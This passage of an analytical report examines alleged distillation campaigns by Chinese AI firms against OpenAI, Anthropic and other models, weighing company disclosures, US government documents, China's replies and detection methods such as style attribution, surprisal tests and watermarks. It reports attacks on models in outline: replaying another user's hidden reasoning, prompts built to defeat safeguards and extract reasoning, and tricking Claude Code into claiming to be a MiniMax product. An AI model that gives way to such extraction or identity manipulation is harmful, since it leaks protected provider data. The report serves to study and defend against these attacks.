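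The requests with the extraction pattern were attempts, "not necessarily successful" ones. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI did not publish a success rate, the models targeted or the number of users linked to Moonshot. If every request had worked, Moonshot or someone else would have collected 16,000 reasoning traces from the two peak days. That is somewhat fewer than the 22,222 that Yu and colleagues used to improve small models at mathematics, but enough to be useful. If one in a hundred had worked, the total would have been 160.

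OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot. Asked for more, it told Johnson it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Detailed evidence could help the operators avoid detection next time, but OpenAI could have given the size of the core cluster at little risk. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the core was 10,000 users, which would make this mainly a Moonshot campaign, or 50, which would leave most of it unexplained.

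Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that the campaign helped Moonshot build Kimi K3, but most of the traffic probably came too late. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the peak, so answers collected at the peak could only have helped a later version or another model. There were few requests in the first half of July, before the release, and developers normally finish most of their training by then. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot trained K3 on data from a different source, Claude Fable 5, and used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o for the earlier Kimi K2.

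None of this rules out earlier harvesting from OpenAI. When Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 by distillation, Brockman said it was "too early" to tell whether the company had distilled OpenAI's models. By September, OpenAI had linked people at or around Moonshot to extraction attempts, but its disclosure does not show that the attempts produced a model.

OpenAI has since blocked the method that let someone replay another user's encrypted reasoning, and it now withholds output that might expose hidden reasoning until it has checked that output. It was still working to extend the protections on its own products to versions of its models hosted by partner companies. Harvesters who are blocked from one service may therefore try the partners' services next.

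### What the companies share

The rivals OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) made the arrangement public in April, citing people familiar with it. OpenAI confirmed it took part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times.

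Cybersecurity firms have long exchanged data on attacks in a similar way. If a harvester uses the same payment card for accounts at OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, one company's discovery can save the other weeks of work. Companies can also use details of a harvester's technique. OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign with the Forum and through government information-sharing channels, and warned that other providers' systems might have the same weakness.

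The companies have not published the information they share with each other, so outsiders cannot tell whether a provider traced a campaign on its own or started from a competitor's list of suspicious accounts.

### Do the reports confirm one another?

To use invented figures, suppose a provider working alone names the wrong company in 10% of its cases. If two such providers investigate independently, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases, and they will name the same wrong company even less often. If the second provider instead starts from the first one's list and repeats 80% of its mistakes, both will name the same wrong company in 8% of cases, so the second accusation barely reduces the risk of error. The real reports lie somewhere between these two situations.

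The claim that DeepSeek's staff used accounts to collect answers has the best independent support. OpenAI's memo linked accounts to DeepSeek employees, and eleven days later Anthropic said that request metadata had led it to specific DeepSeek researchers. The two companies were examining logs from different products. They may have shared information, since Anthropic said that industry partners had confirmed some of its findings, but OpenAI had been investigating DeepSeek since early 2025. Microsoft's observation adds less because it concerned the same events, with data leaving through OpenAI's own API, and became part of a joint investigation.

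The agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI on Moonshot is newer and harder to assess. Both say that people linked to the company replayed protected reasoning in new conversations in summer 2026. Anthropic gives more detail, including the size of a relay and how Moonshot saved the reasoning signatures. OpenAI published its attribution later the same month, gave no grounds for it and was by then sharing information with Anthropic. The technique is not distinctive to Moonshot either, since Anthropic says DeepSeek also used it and independent researchers discovered a very similar one. OpenAI's finding somewhat strengthens the case against Moonshot, but how much depends on evidence that OpenAI has not published.

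Google's February report confirms that people try to extract reasoning from Gemini, but not that Chinese companies do. Commentators have often missed this. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, wrote that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all blamed Chinese companies in February. Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee that all major American AI companies had done so, including Google and xAI, and cited Google's report. ARY News (2026), in *Hackers flooding Gemini AI with prompts to copy model capabilities*, reported that Google blamed adversaries in China, Russia and North Korea, apparently because the same report covers state-backed hackers from those countries. Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher, accurately cited the February documents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together in a footnote to her Senate testimony, but a reader who did not open them could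 assume that all three accuse the same firms.

xAI appears to have published no case of its own. NSA, CISA and FBI list its Grok models among those that DeepSeek and Moonshot harvested, and they list Gemini models for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If Google and xAI supplied the evidence, the agencies' lists would reflect what two more providers saw. The lists do not give a source for each entry, however, so they may also draw on intelligence or on what OpenAI and Anthropic told the government.

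Anthropic seems to be the only provider that has published a detailed accusation against Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu, Xiaomi or SenseTime. OpenAI may be able to check part of the case against Zhipu. The agencies say Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, so OpenAI may be the unnamed company whose model Zhipu used for its hacking challenges. If so, OpenAI's logs should contain those challenges.

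## What has the US government said, and how has China answered?

Governments can have sources that companies lack, such as intercepted messages and informants, so an official finding could independently confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI report. American lawmakers and officials have set out the accusation in three main documents: a House committee's report of April 2025, a White House memo of April 2026 and the security agencies' advisory of September 2026. The House report's account of distillation draws heavily on what companies told the committee. The memo and the advisory do not disclose their sources, though the advisory contains some clues.

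### The House report on DeepSeek, April 2025

*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, came out three months after R1. It states as fact that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China and manipulates its answers to suit party propaganda. It is slightly more cautious about distillation, concluding that it is "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful methods to copy leading American models.

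In its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee's majority dropped that qualification and stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained on unlawfully acquired material. No court had considered the matter, so "unlawful" was the committee's own legal opinion.

Besides the "dozens" of accounts that industry leaders described, the committee had a statement from OpenAI. According to CyberScoop, an unnamed executive wrote that an internal review had found DeepSeek employees at fault. They had "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs", according to the report as quoted by CTech, a technology news site. This was much firmer than OpenAI's public comment in January 2025 that DeepSeek "may have" used its output. The statement to the committee covers step 1 and suggests a purpose, but OpenAI could not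 see whether the reasoning went into R1.

Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI had influenced the congressional committee's report. Even if OpenAI had not, the report's conclusion on distillation is best read as OpenAI's claim, which the committee endorsed.

### The White House memo, April 2026

A year later, the White House extended the accusation from one company to an unnamed group. On 23 April 2026, Kratsios wrote in a memo to the heads of federal departments, NSTM-4, that the government had information about deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, most of them based in China. He wrote that they were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted by Asia Times, and prompts designed to defeat the models' safeguards.

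Kratsios did not say what the information was. The number of accounts is consistent with the 24,000 that Anthropic published two months earlier, so he may have been repeating that figure. But he also promised to tell American AI companies about "the tactics employed and actors involved", according to Just Security. That suggests the government knew things at least some companies did not, although it could have been passing one company's findings to another.

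The memo makes more modest claims about the results than much of the later rhetoric. Kratsios wrote that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he complained that they let foreign companies release products that look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. He also warned that the copiers could remove safety protections.

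Press coverage again changed who was accused. Kratsios had written only that the actors were based mainly in China, but Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called them "China-backed actors", which implies state support (step 5).

He became more specific in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In a public post, he accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of switching quickly between access methods to avoid detection. *Chinese AI Company Accused of Stealing Data from American Company*, a story in the conservative Western Journal, adds that the administration believed Moonshot had trained K3 on Anthropic's flagship model. Neither the story nor the post as quoted there includes a count of accounts or requests.

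### The joint advisory, September 2026

The advisory is the most detailed of the three documents. For each of the six companies, NSA, CISA and FBI named American models that the company had harvested and, in most cases, the skills it wanted. For example, DeepSeek's targets included legal work, creative writing and question answering, and Moonshot's were programming, mathematics and material for reinforcement learning.

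The section headed "Attribution" does not explain how the agencies linked any of this to the companies. It contains no account numbers, internet addresses or sample prompts, and its dates are no more precise than "late 2025". Anthropic had given more detail in February.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development and not a supplement to it. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is evidence of how much a company wanted the data, but it doesn't show that the company's models depend on it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion harvested tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. A small set of good reasoning traces can still matter a great deal in the later stages of training, so we can't tell from volume alone whether the agencies are right.

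Just Security, which favours sanctions, conceded in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. The advisory provided no measurements of this. In October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither the agencies nor Anthropic had quantified distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

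The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, which they did not estimate. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which stated that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. People were therefore wrong to quote it as the full cost of the model.

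### Do the dates add up?

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek harvested 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Some of those models, including GPT-5, came out after that period. Comparing the dates also requires accounting for DeepSeek's reuse of names, since it released one updated version of R1 and several of V3.

| Released | American models on the agencies' list | DeepSeek versions |
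|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | |
| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| March 2025 | | V3-0324 |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | R1-0528 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
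| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

OpenAI never sold models called GPT-4 Mini or GPT-4 Nano. The table is based on the assumption that the agencies meant GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. "GPT-4 Mini" could instead mean GPT-4o mini, which came out in July 2024.

At most three of the 12 models could therefore have contributed to the original V3 and R1, but many of the others could have contributed to later versions. DeepSeek could have used answers from Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews for R1-0528, and answers from Grok 4 for V3.1. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out only about two weeks before V3.1, which left little time for collection and training, but they could have contributed to V3.2. Sonnet 4.5 came out on the same day as V3.2-Exp, so of these versions only December's V3.2 could have used its answers.

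This explanation accounts for the agencies' list but not their dates. Harvesting for V3.2 must have continued into the autumn of 2025, well after "mid-2025". Advance testing is a poor explanation for a large campaign, though it might have given a few outsiders access to GPT-5 some weeks early. The agencies also describe R1 as "released in early 2025", so they seem to have had the original version in mind. The simplest explanation is a drafting error in which someone probably combined a record that ran to late 2025 with an earlier end date.

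The absence of o1 from the list is a bigger problem for the claim about the original R1 than a wrong end date would be. o1 was available before R1 and was the obvious source of the "reasoning outputs" that OpenAI described to the House committee. If DeepSeek did train R1 on o1's reasoning, the agencies left out the most relevant model. If they omitted it for lack of evidence, their case on R1 depends mainly on GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

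The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. The agencies wrote that the company improved its M2 model with data from several models including Gemini 3 Pro, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro until November. The agencies could have been referring to an update such as M2.1, which came out in December. The dates in the StepFun entry are consistent. The newest of the nine American models it lists is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which fits the stated period of late 2025 to early 2026.

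Nobody seems to have checked the agencies' 18-entry list for Moonshot closely. It includes one Google image model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and under its nickname, "Nano Banana". It also includes GPT-3, a 2020 model whose original versions OpenAI withdrew from its API more than a year before the alleged campaign began. The agencies may have meant GPT-3.5 or o3.

The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model. OpenAI published it in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, so it is not an example of what the agencies call "restricted proprietary functionalities".

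The campaigns may still have happened, but these mistakes show that the agencies did not compare the lists with public release dates. Readers therefore have less reason to trust the details they cannot check.

### Where the agencies' information may have come from

Some entries appear to come from company records. For example, the agencies reported that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product, which Anthropic could have seen in its logs.

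The advisory also names StepFun, which no American AI company appears to have publicly accused, so the agencies must have relied on intelligence or on something a company told them privately. OpenAI's logs are an unlikely source for the claim about GPT-oss-20b, because users can download that model and run it themselves. A record of Moonshot's use of it might come from a service that hosts many companies' models, from Moonshot's published research or from inside Moonshot. The advisory probably combines government and company sources, but the agencies did not say which claims came from which.

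Anthropic published its long report two days later, on 10 September. Both the agencies and Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.AI). The agencies also named StepFun, and Anthropic also named Xiaomi and SenseTime. The two documents agree much less on models and dates.

| Company | Claude models and period, according to the agencies | Claude models and period, according to Anthropic |
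|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; late 2024 to mid-2025 | Opus; July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.1, Fable 5; since mid-2025 | Mainly Opus in the relay; May to July 2026 |
| Alibaba | "Claude-4", Opus, Sonnet; late 2025 | Opus 4.6 and 4.7; May to July 2026 |
| Zhipu | Opus 4.8; by mid-2026 | Opus 4.8 and 4.6; June and July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, Sonnet 4, Opus; late 2025 | No models or dates for its alleged reseller |

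Only the Zhipu entries clearly describe the same activity. The agencies' reference to Opus 4.8, which CyberInsider also reports, fits Anthropic's account of Zhipu collecting that model's reasoning in June. For DeepSeek and Alibaba, the periods do not overlap. Both documents could be right if the agencies are describing earlier campaigns and Anthropic later ones, but then neither confirms the other's details.

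The agencies went further than Anthropic in their claims about Moonshot. They wrote that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which is a claim about step 3. Anthropic named no Kimi model in its report, though its logs should show any such use of Fable. Anthropic may have told the government more than it told the public, or the agencies may have had another source.

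The quantities don't match well either. The agencies counted "millions" of exchanges between the six companies and all the American providers since late 2024. Anthropic alone attributed almost 190 million exchanges to four of the six in 2026. "Millions" is accurate, but anyone who knew Anthropic's figure would probably have written "hundreds of millions". The agencies may have finished their analysis before they received that figure.

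### China's replies

Chinese officials have answered each round of accusations, mostly in general terms. After the April memo, China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, SC Media reported. When Kratsios named Moonshot in July, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance and said that China opposed turning trade and technology into political tools. In the version of his statement that the embassy relayed, he did not address whether Moonshot used Claude.

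China's commerce ministry gave the fullest reply on 9 September, the day after the advisory. It called the accusations groundless in fact and in law. It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies on the pretext of distillation, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. In the same statement, the ministry offered to discuss AI risks in the dialogue that the two presidents had agreed to hold.

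Much of the ministry's argument is that distillation is a neutral technique that everyone uses. The agencies had already accepted that distillation can be legitimate. They objected to fake accounts, hidden routes and breaches of the providers' terms, and defending the technique does not address those objections.

The ministry also accused Washington of double standards. It said that American companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. The comparison is only partly fair, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many models for anyone to use, so an American company can usually distil them without deceiving anybody. The accusation is stronger against companies such as xAI, whose owner has admitted using OpenAI's output.

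The ministry also accused some American AI companies of abusing a dominant market position by imposing "overly broad geographic restrictions" and other unfair conditions. If the ban on Chinese customers is illegitimate, getting round it is less serious, but this argument doesn't show that nobody did so.

State media questioned the evidence more directly. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* said the agencies had "provided no evidence", and quoted a Beijing professor, Liu Wei, who accused Washington of forcibly linking companies' work to the government and the military. That complaint is fair when applied to the agencies' assertion that the Chinese government "likely" knew of the harvesting. The agencies made specific claims about the harvesting itself but did not publish the evidence behind them. A critic could have tested several of those claims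 by checking dates, but the ministry's statement did not mention the dates.

Chinese officials have been less dismissive in private. At the July talks in Chengdu, they offered to act against real intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to the Reuters investigation published by Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had since asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. Asking for such guidance is not an admission of wrongdoing, but if the source is right, the request suggests that developers care about a distinction that the commerce ministry's public statement hardly acknowledges.

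### The House bill on model theft

The main proposal in Congress is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April with John Moolenaar, the chairman of the China committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, as IAPS reported.

The bill would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. Officials would publish a list of the attackers, report to Congress and update their findings every year for three years. They would then vote on adding those entities to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a licence to sell technology to anyone on that list, and the government usually denies it. The president could also freeze the entities' assets.

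Two of the required findings would fill large gaps in the public evidence. The government would have to document any material help from foreign governments (step 5) and assess the attacks' economic and security consequences. Just Security also expects findings on how much distillation contributes to each laboratory's work. It argues that such a record would improve a debate that had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted American companies.

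The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that supports the bill in principle, objected in July that the bill's definition of model extraction was too broad because it relied heavily on breaches of terms of service. A list drawn up under that definition could mix large covert campaigns with ordinary rule-breaking. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

### Sanctions and listings

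By December, the US government had punished several Chinese AI companies and their affiliates, but apparently none for distillation. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List for distillation as of 15 October.

An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the administration held back that listing and more than 100 others to avoid angering Beijing, two people told Reuters. AsiaOne's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, which carries the story, does not give the committee's reasons, but it reports older allegations that DeepSeek had military ties and tried to obtain restricted chips. Because diplomacy played such a large part, the absence of penalties is weak evidence that officials doubt the distillation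 allegations.

The US government has taken two measures against Alibaba. The Pentagon put it on a list of alleged Chinese military companies in June, and on 23 November the Commerce Department put Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on the Entity List. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that the department cited a risk that Apex and six other firms would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not describe any specific violation by Apex. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted chips.

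A US rule that took effect on 19 November also requires licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule applies whether or not a company has harvested chatbot outputs.

On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates over AI secrets stolen from Google. Zhisuan's founder, Linwei Ding, was a Google engineer who copied more than 2,000 pages of internal documents. The department used a law against trade-secret theft that took effect in January 2023. IAPS had suggested using the same law against distillers, so these sanctions are easily mistaken for a response to distillation, but Ding did not need to question Gemini through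 a chatbot account to get the secrets. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

### Has a court tested any of the evidence?

No lawsuit or criminal charge over the alleged Chinese harvesting appears to have become public by early December 2026. That means no judge has examined Anthropic's or OpenAI's logs, and no defence lawyer has questioned the investigators who linked accounts to companies. The Center for Data Innovation thinks existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably inadequate for extraction on this scale. A provider that sued would also have to reveal much more about its detection methods than any provider has published so far.

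Alibaba's lawsuit over the Pentagon list is about alleged military ties, not chatbot accounts. Alibaba won a preliminary injunction on 26 October, but only against a rule that had discouraged lobbyists from working for the company. The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting* reports that the judge did not rule on the listing itself. The court wants to examine the Pentagon's evidence first, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026).

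Ding's case did go to trial, and in January a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, a more serious offence that requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. KSAT's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026), China's commerce ministry said that the resulting sanctions had no factual basis, although the jury had found the evidence of theft convincing.

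## Do the models show traces of another model's answers, and how much did they gain?

No court has tested the providers' logs, but outsiders can examine the accused companies' models. Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and anyone can query the rest. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, the model may show some of Claude's habits as well as its skills.

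Researchers look for traces of another model's answers in what a model calls itself, its writing style, the probabilities it assigns to words, and hidden watermarks. All of these tests are harder to interpret because a developer can also pick up Claude's text from ordinary web pages.

### Models that give the wrong name

Chatbots sometimes name the wrong company when asked who made them. *Just Ask* (2026) reports this for 11 of 41 models (27%), of which five named OpenAI and four named Anthropic. OpenAI and DeepSeek were both named in place of StepFun, one of the six companies in the agencies' advisory. But models from Mistral, a French company, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, also named Anthropic, and no provider appears to have accused either organization of harvesting.

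The web has many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, and a model can learn the name from those. Some companies also build on other companies' models. TNG, a German firm, assembles models from DeepSeek's published weights, so a TNG model that names DeepSeek is partly right. Other answers are invented, as when Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI" as its developer.

The test also misses undisputed distillation. Microsoft openly used text from GPT models to train Phi-4, but Phi-4 mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft together with OpenAI, as its developer, according to *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025). The same paper reports that Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude in response to prompts designed to get round its instructions, but warns that models make up some of these answers. A wrong name is a reason to look further, but the name a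 model gives is weak evidence for or against distillation.

### Writing style

*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared wording was also an unreliable way to identify the "teacher" model whose answers a "student" model was trained on. Grammatical patterns, such as a preference for certain sequences of nouns, verbs and adjectives, carried over better from teacher to student.

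Current models can recognise such habits without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 companies write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked five leading models which company's model had written each text, without giving a list of candidates. The best of the five, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly named the company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of those by the other eight companies' models.

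Fable 5.2 correctly attributed to Moonshot 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 (January 2026), 77% of those by Kimi K2.6 (April) and none of the 75 by Kimi K3 (July). Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude.

This could simply mean that the detectors guess a famous company when they don't recognise a new model, as they often do. Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% of the time when it named OpenAI. Opus 5.5 and Argon had already mistaken about 90% of the texts by Kimi K2, from September 2025, for Claude's.

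Desai and colleagues therefore looked at the reasons the detectors gave. For most of the open-weight models mistaken for Claude, the detectors mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests they were guessing. But for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all three detectors noted the same dry wit as in Claude's own texts, and Argon also noted Claude's habit of putting spaces around dashes. The detectors found these traits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A statistical analysis of the texts that did not rely on the detectors found the same shift.

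Web text doesn't easily explain the resemblance to Claude. Claude's answers have been accumulating online for years, which should have made many companies' models gradually more like Claude, but Kimi changed a lot between April and July while other companies' models came to resemble GPT. Moonshot and Zhipu more likely added a lot of Claude-like text to their training data. That supports step 3, that they trained particular models on the answers, and the timing fits the campaigns that Anthropic reported. But the style does not show where the text came from. Moonshot could have bought saved conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did, or learned from another model that had itself learned from Claude.

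The results for Alibaba fit Anthropic's account less well. Anthropic says Alibaba trained several models, including Qwen 3.6, on Claude's reasoning. But Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 89% of the texts by a small version of Qwen 3.6 to Alibaba, and the detectors attributed most texts by the newer Qwen3.8 Max to GPT. Alibaba may have left Claude's data out of the small version, or training on Claude's reasoning about software may not affect how a model writes an opinion piece. Either way, a company can apparently distil another company's model on a large scale without this showing in its own model's writing style.

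### Comparing a model with its predecessor

If a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can measure how well the model predicts another model's text. A model usually finds text of the kind it trained on less surprising. But some text is easy for any model to predict, so Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, also measured the surprise of an earlier model from the same family. Their score for a possible teacher's text y is

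$$f = \ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

ℓ is the average surprisal per token (the negative logarithm of the token's probability), S is the suspected student and R is its predecessor. The score is high if S predicts this teacher's text much better than R does.

For example, suppose a new model from Lantern, an invented company, has an average surprise of 1.2 on Claude's text and 1.1 on Gemini's, while Lantern's previous model had averages of 1.5 and 1.2. The score is the drop in surprise, which is 0.3 for Claude and 0.1 for Gemini. This suggests that Claude is the likelier teacher, even though the new model's surprise is lower on Gemini's text.

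When the researchers had trained the students themselves, the method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students. When it used only the newer model's surprise, without the predecessor, it never correctly identified two of the three teachers.

Deciding whether any of the candidates had taught a model was harder. The test detected distillation in 13 of the 19 students. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, the test did not wrongly identify any of the others as the teacher. But it did so in five of 19 cases when the researchers set its threshold without any examples from the true teacher. Among seven public models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, it detected distillation in six, with no false positives.

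Outsiders can't properly run this test with Claude or GPT as the suspected teacher, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not show their models' full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, the test no longer identified R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own models' traces and could run the test themselves. For example, Anthropic could test whether Kimi K3 predicts Claude's hidden reasoning much better than Kimi K2.6 does, and publish the result. Neither company appears to have published such a test.

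Web text is less of a problem here than in the other tests because the predecessor was trained on it too, though the newer model has usually been trained on newer pages. In one experiment, the test identified the right teacher after a student had trained on only 32 examples. Such a sensitive test might also detect answers that a developer collected from the web by accident, but the researchers did not test this.

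The researchers also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1 itself. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the list of possible teachers. In a second test, the researchers looked for unusual characters that o1 uses more often than other models do. The signal was 0.94 in R1, 0.06 to 0.07 in students they had trained on o1's answers, and at most 0.04 in models that presumably had no such training.

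A signal more than 12 times as strong as in models known to have learned from o1 is suspicious in itself. Part of it may come from a poor comparison, because the predecessor used was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model. The main test also gave an odd result for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. It ranked DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview as the models GPT-OSS-120B had most likely learned from. For that test, the researchers had to use GPT-2 XL, from 2019, as the predecessor.

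Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary, which seems right. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also gave money for the research, but they published the awkward result about OpenAI's model as well as the one about DeepSeek's.

### What DeepSeek says about R1's data

DeepSeek answered the accusation about o1 in the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025. The company wrote that it had trained V3-Base, the model from which it developed R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books, and had not deliberately added text generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers from those models, so V3-Base might have learned from them indirectly. In its exchanges with the referees, DeepSeek also denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

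Web pages are a plausible source for traces of GPT-4, which people had used for well over a year before DeepSeek released V3. They're a weaker explanation for traces of o1, because OpenAI released the preview of o1 only three months before V3. Outsiders can't check DeepSeek's account directly, since the company published R1's weights but not its training data. The account also doesn't cover later models, such as V3.2. Only those later models could have used many of the American models on the agencies' list.

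One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Nature that he could not be certain R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's method showed that the method probably worked well enough without them. That makes DeepSeek's account more believable, although DeepSeek could have used the examples even if it didn't need them.

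### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can also mark its model's text in advance. When a model has several good options for the next word, it normally picks among them at random. A watermark replaces this random choice with one that depends on a secret key. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether a text matches the key's pattern more often than expected by chance.

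A student model trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark's pattern, an effect researchers call radioactivity. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which a student's text matched the pattern so closely that the odds of this happening by chance were below 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Results are much weaker under other conditions. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,200 students trained on a watermarked model's mathematical reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the best earlier method that needed only the student's text caught 29% of the students if the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 1.3% if it depended on three.

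The researchers, who work at Meta, developed a method that caught 79% and 45%. They feed the suspect's text into a small model and calculate how its weights would have to change to make that text more likely. They do the same with text that the teacher wrote using the real key, and with text it wrote using decoy keys. After removing the changes that ordinary text on the subject also causes, they check which key's text produces changes most like the suspect's. The probability of a result at least this good by chance is

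$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of decoy keys that match at least as well}}{1+\text{number of decoy keys}}$$

If the real key beats all 999 decoys, the p-value is 0.001. The signal remained after the researchers compressed the student model or trained it further with reinforcement learning, but more training on unmarked text could weaken the signal. Their largest student model had 8.2 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have.

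Hidden marks may even reveal a teacher that only gave grades. In the *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) experiments, the teacher supplied no text, but a hidden pattern in its scores showed up in how the student solved problems. A provider could use this to detect companies that have Claude grade their models' work, as DeepSeek allegedly did. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) mark text in a more targeted way, using a stand-in student to choose the words that should leave the most detectable mark. They report little loss in answer quality.

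Future Claude models will watermark their text to comply with the European Union's AI Act, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the commitment covers models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026. The campaigns Anthropic has counted all ended by July, before the commitment took effect. But if a company trains its next model on answers from Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, the mark may be detectable.

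A watermark match would show that a model had trained on Claude's text, but not that its developer had used fake accounts, because the text could have come from answers other people posted on the web. Anthropic holds the key, so outsiders would have to trust its test unless it let an independent auditor run one.

### What small models gain from a stronger one

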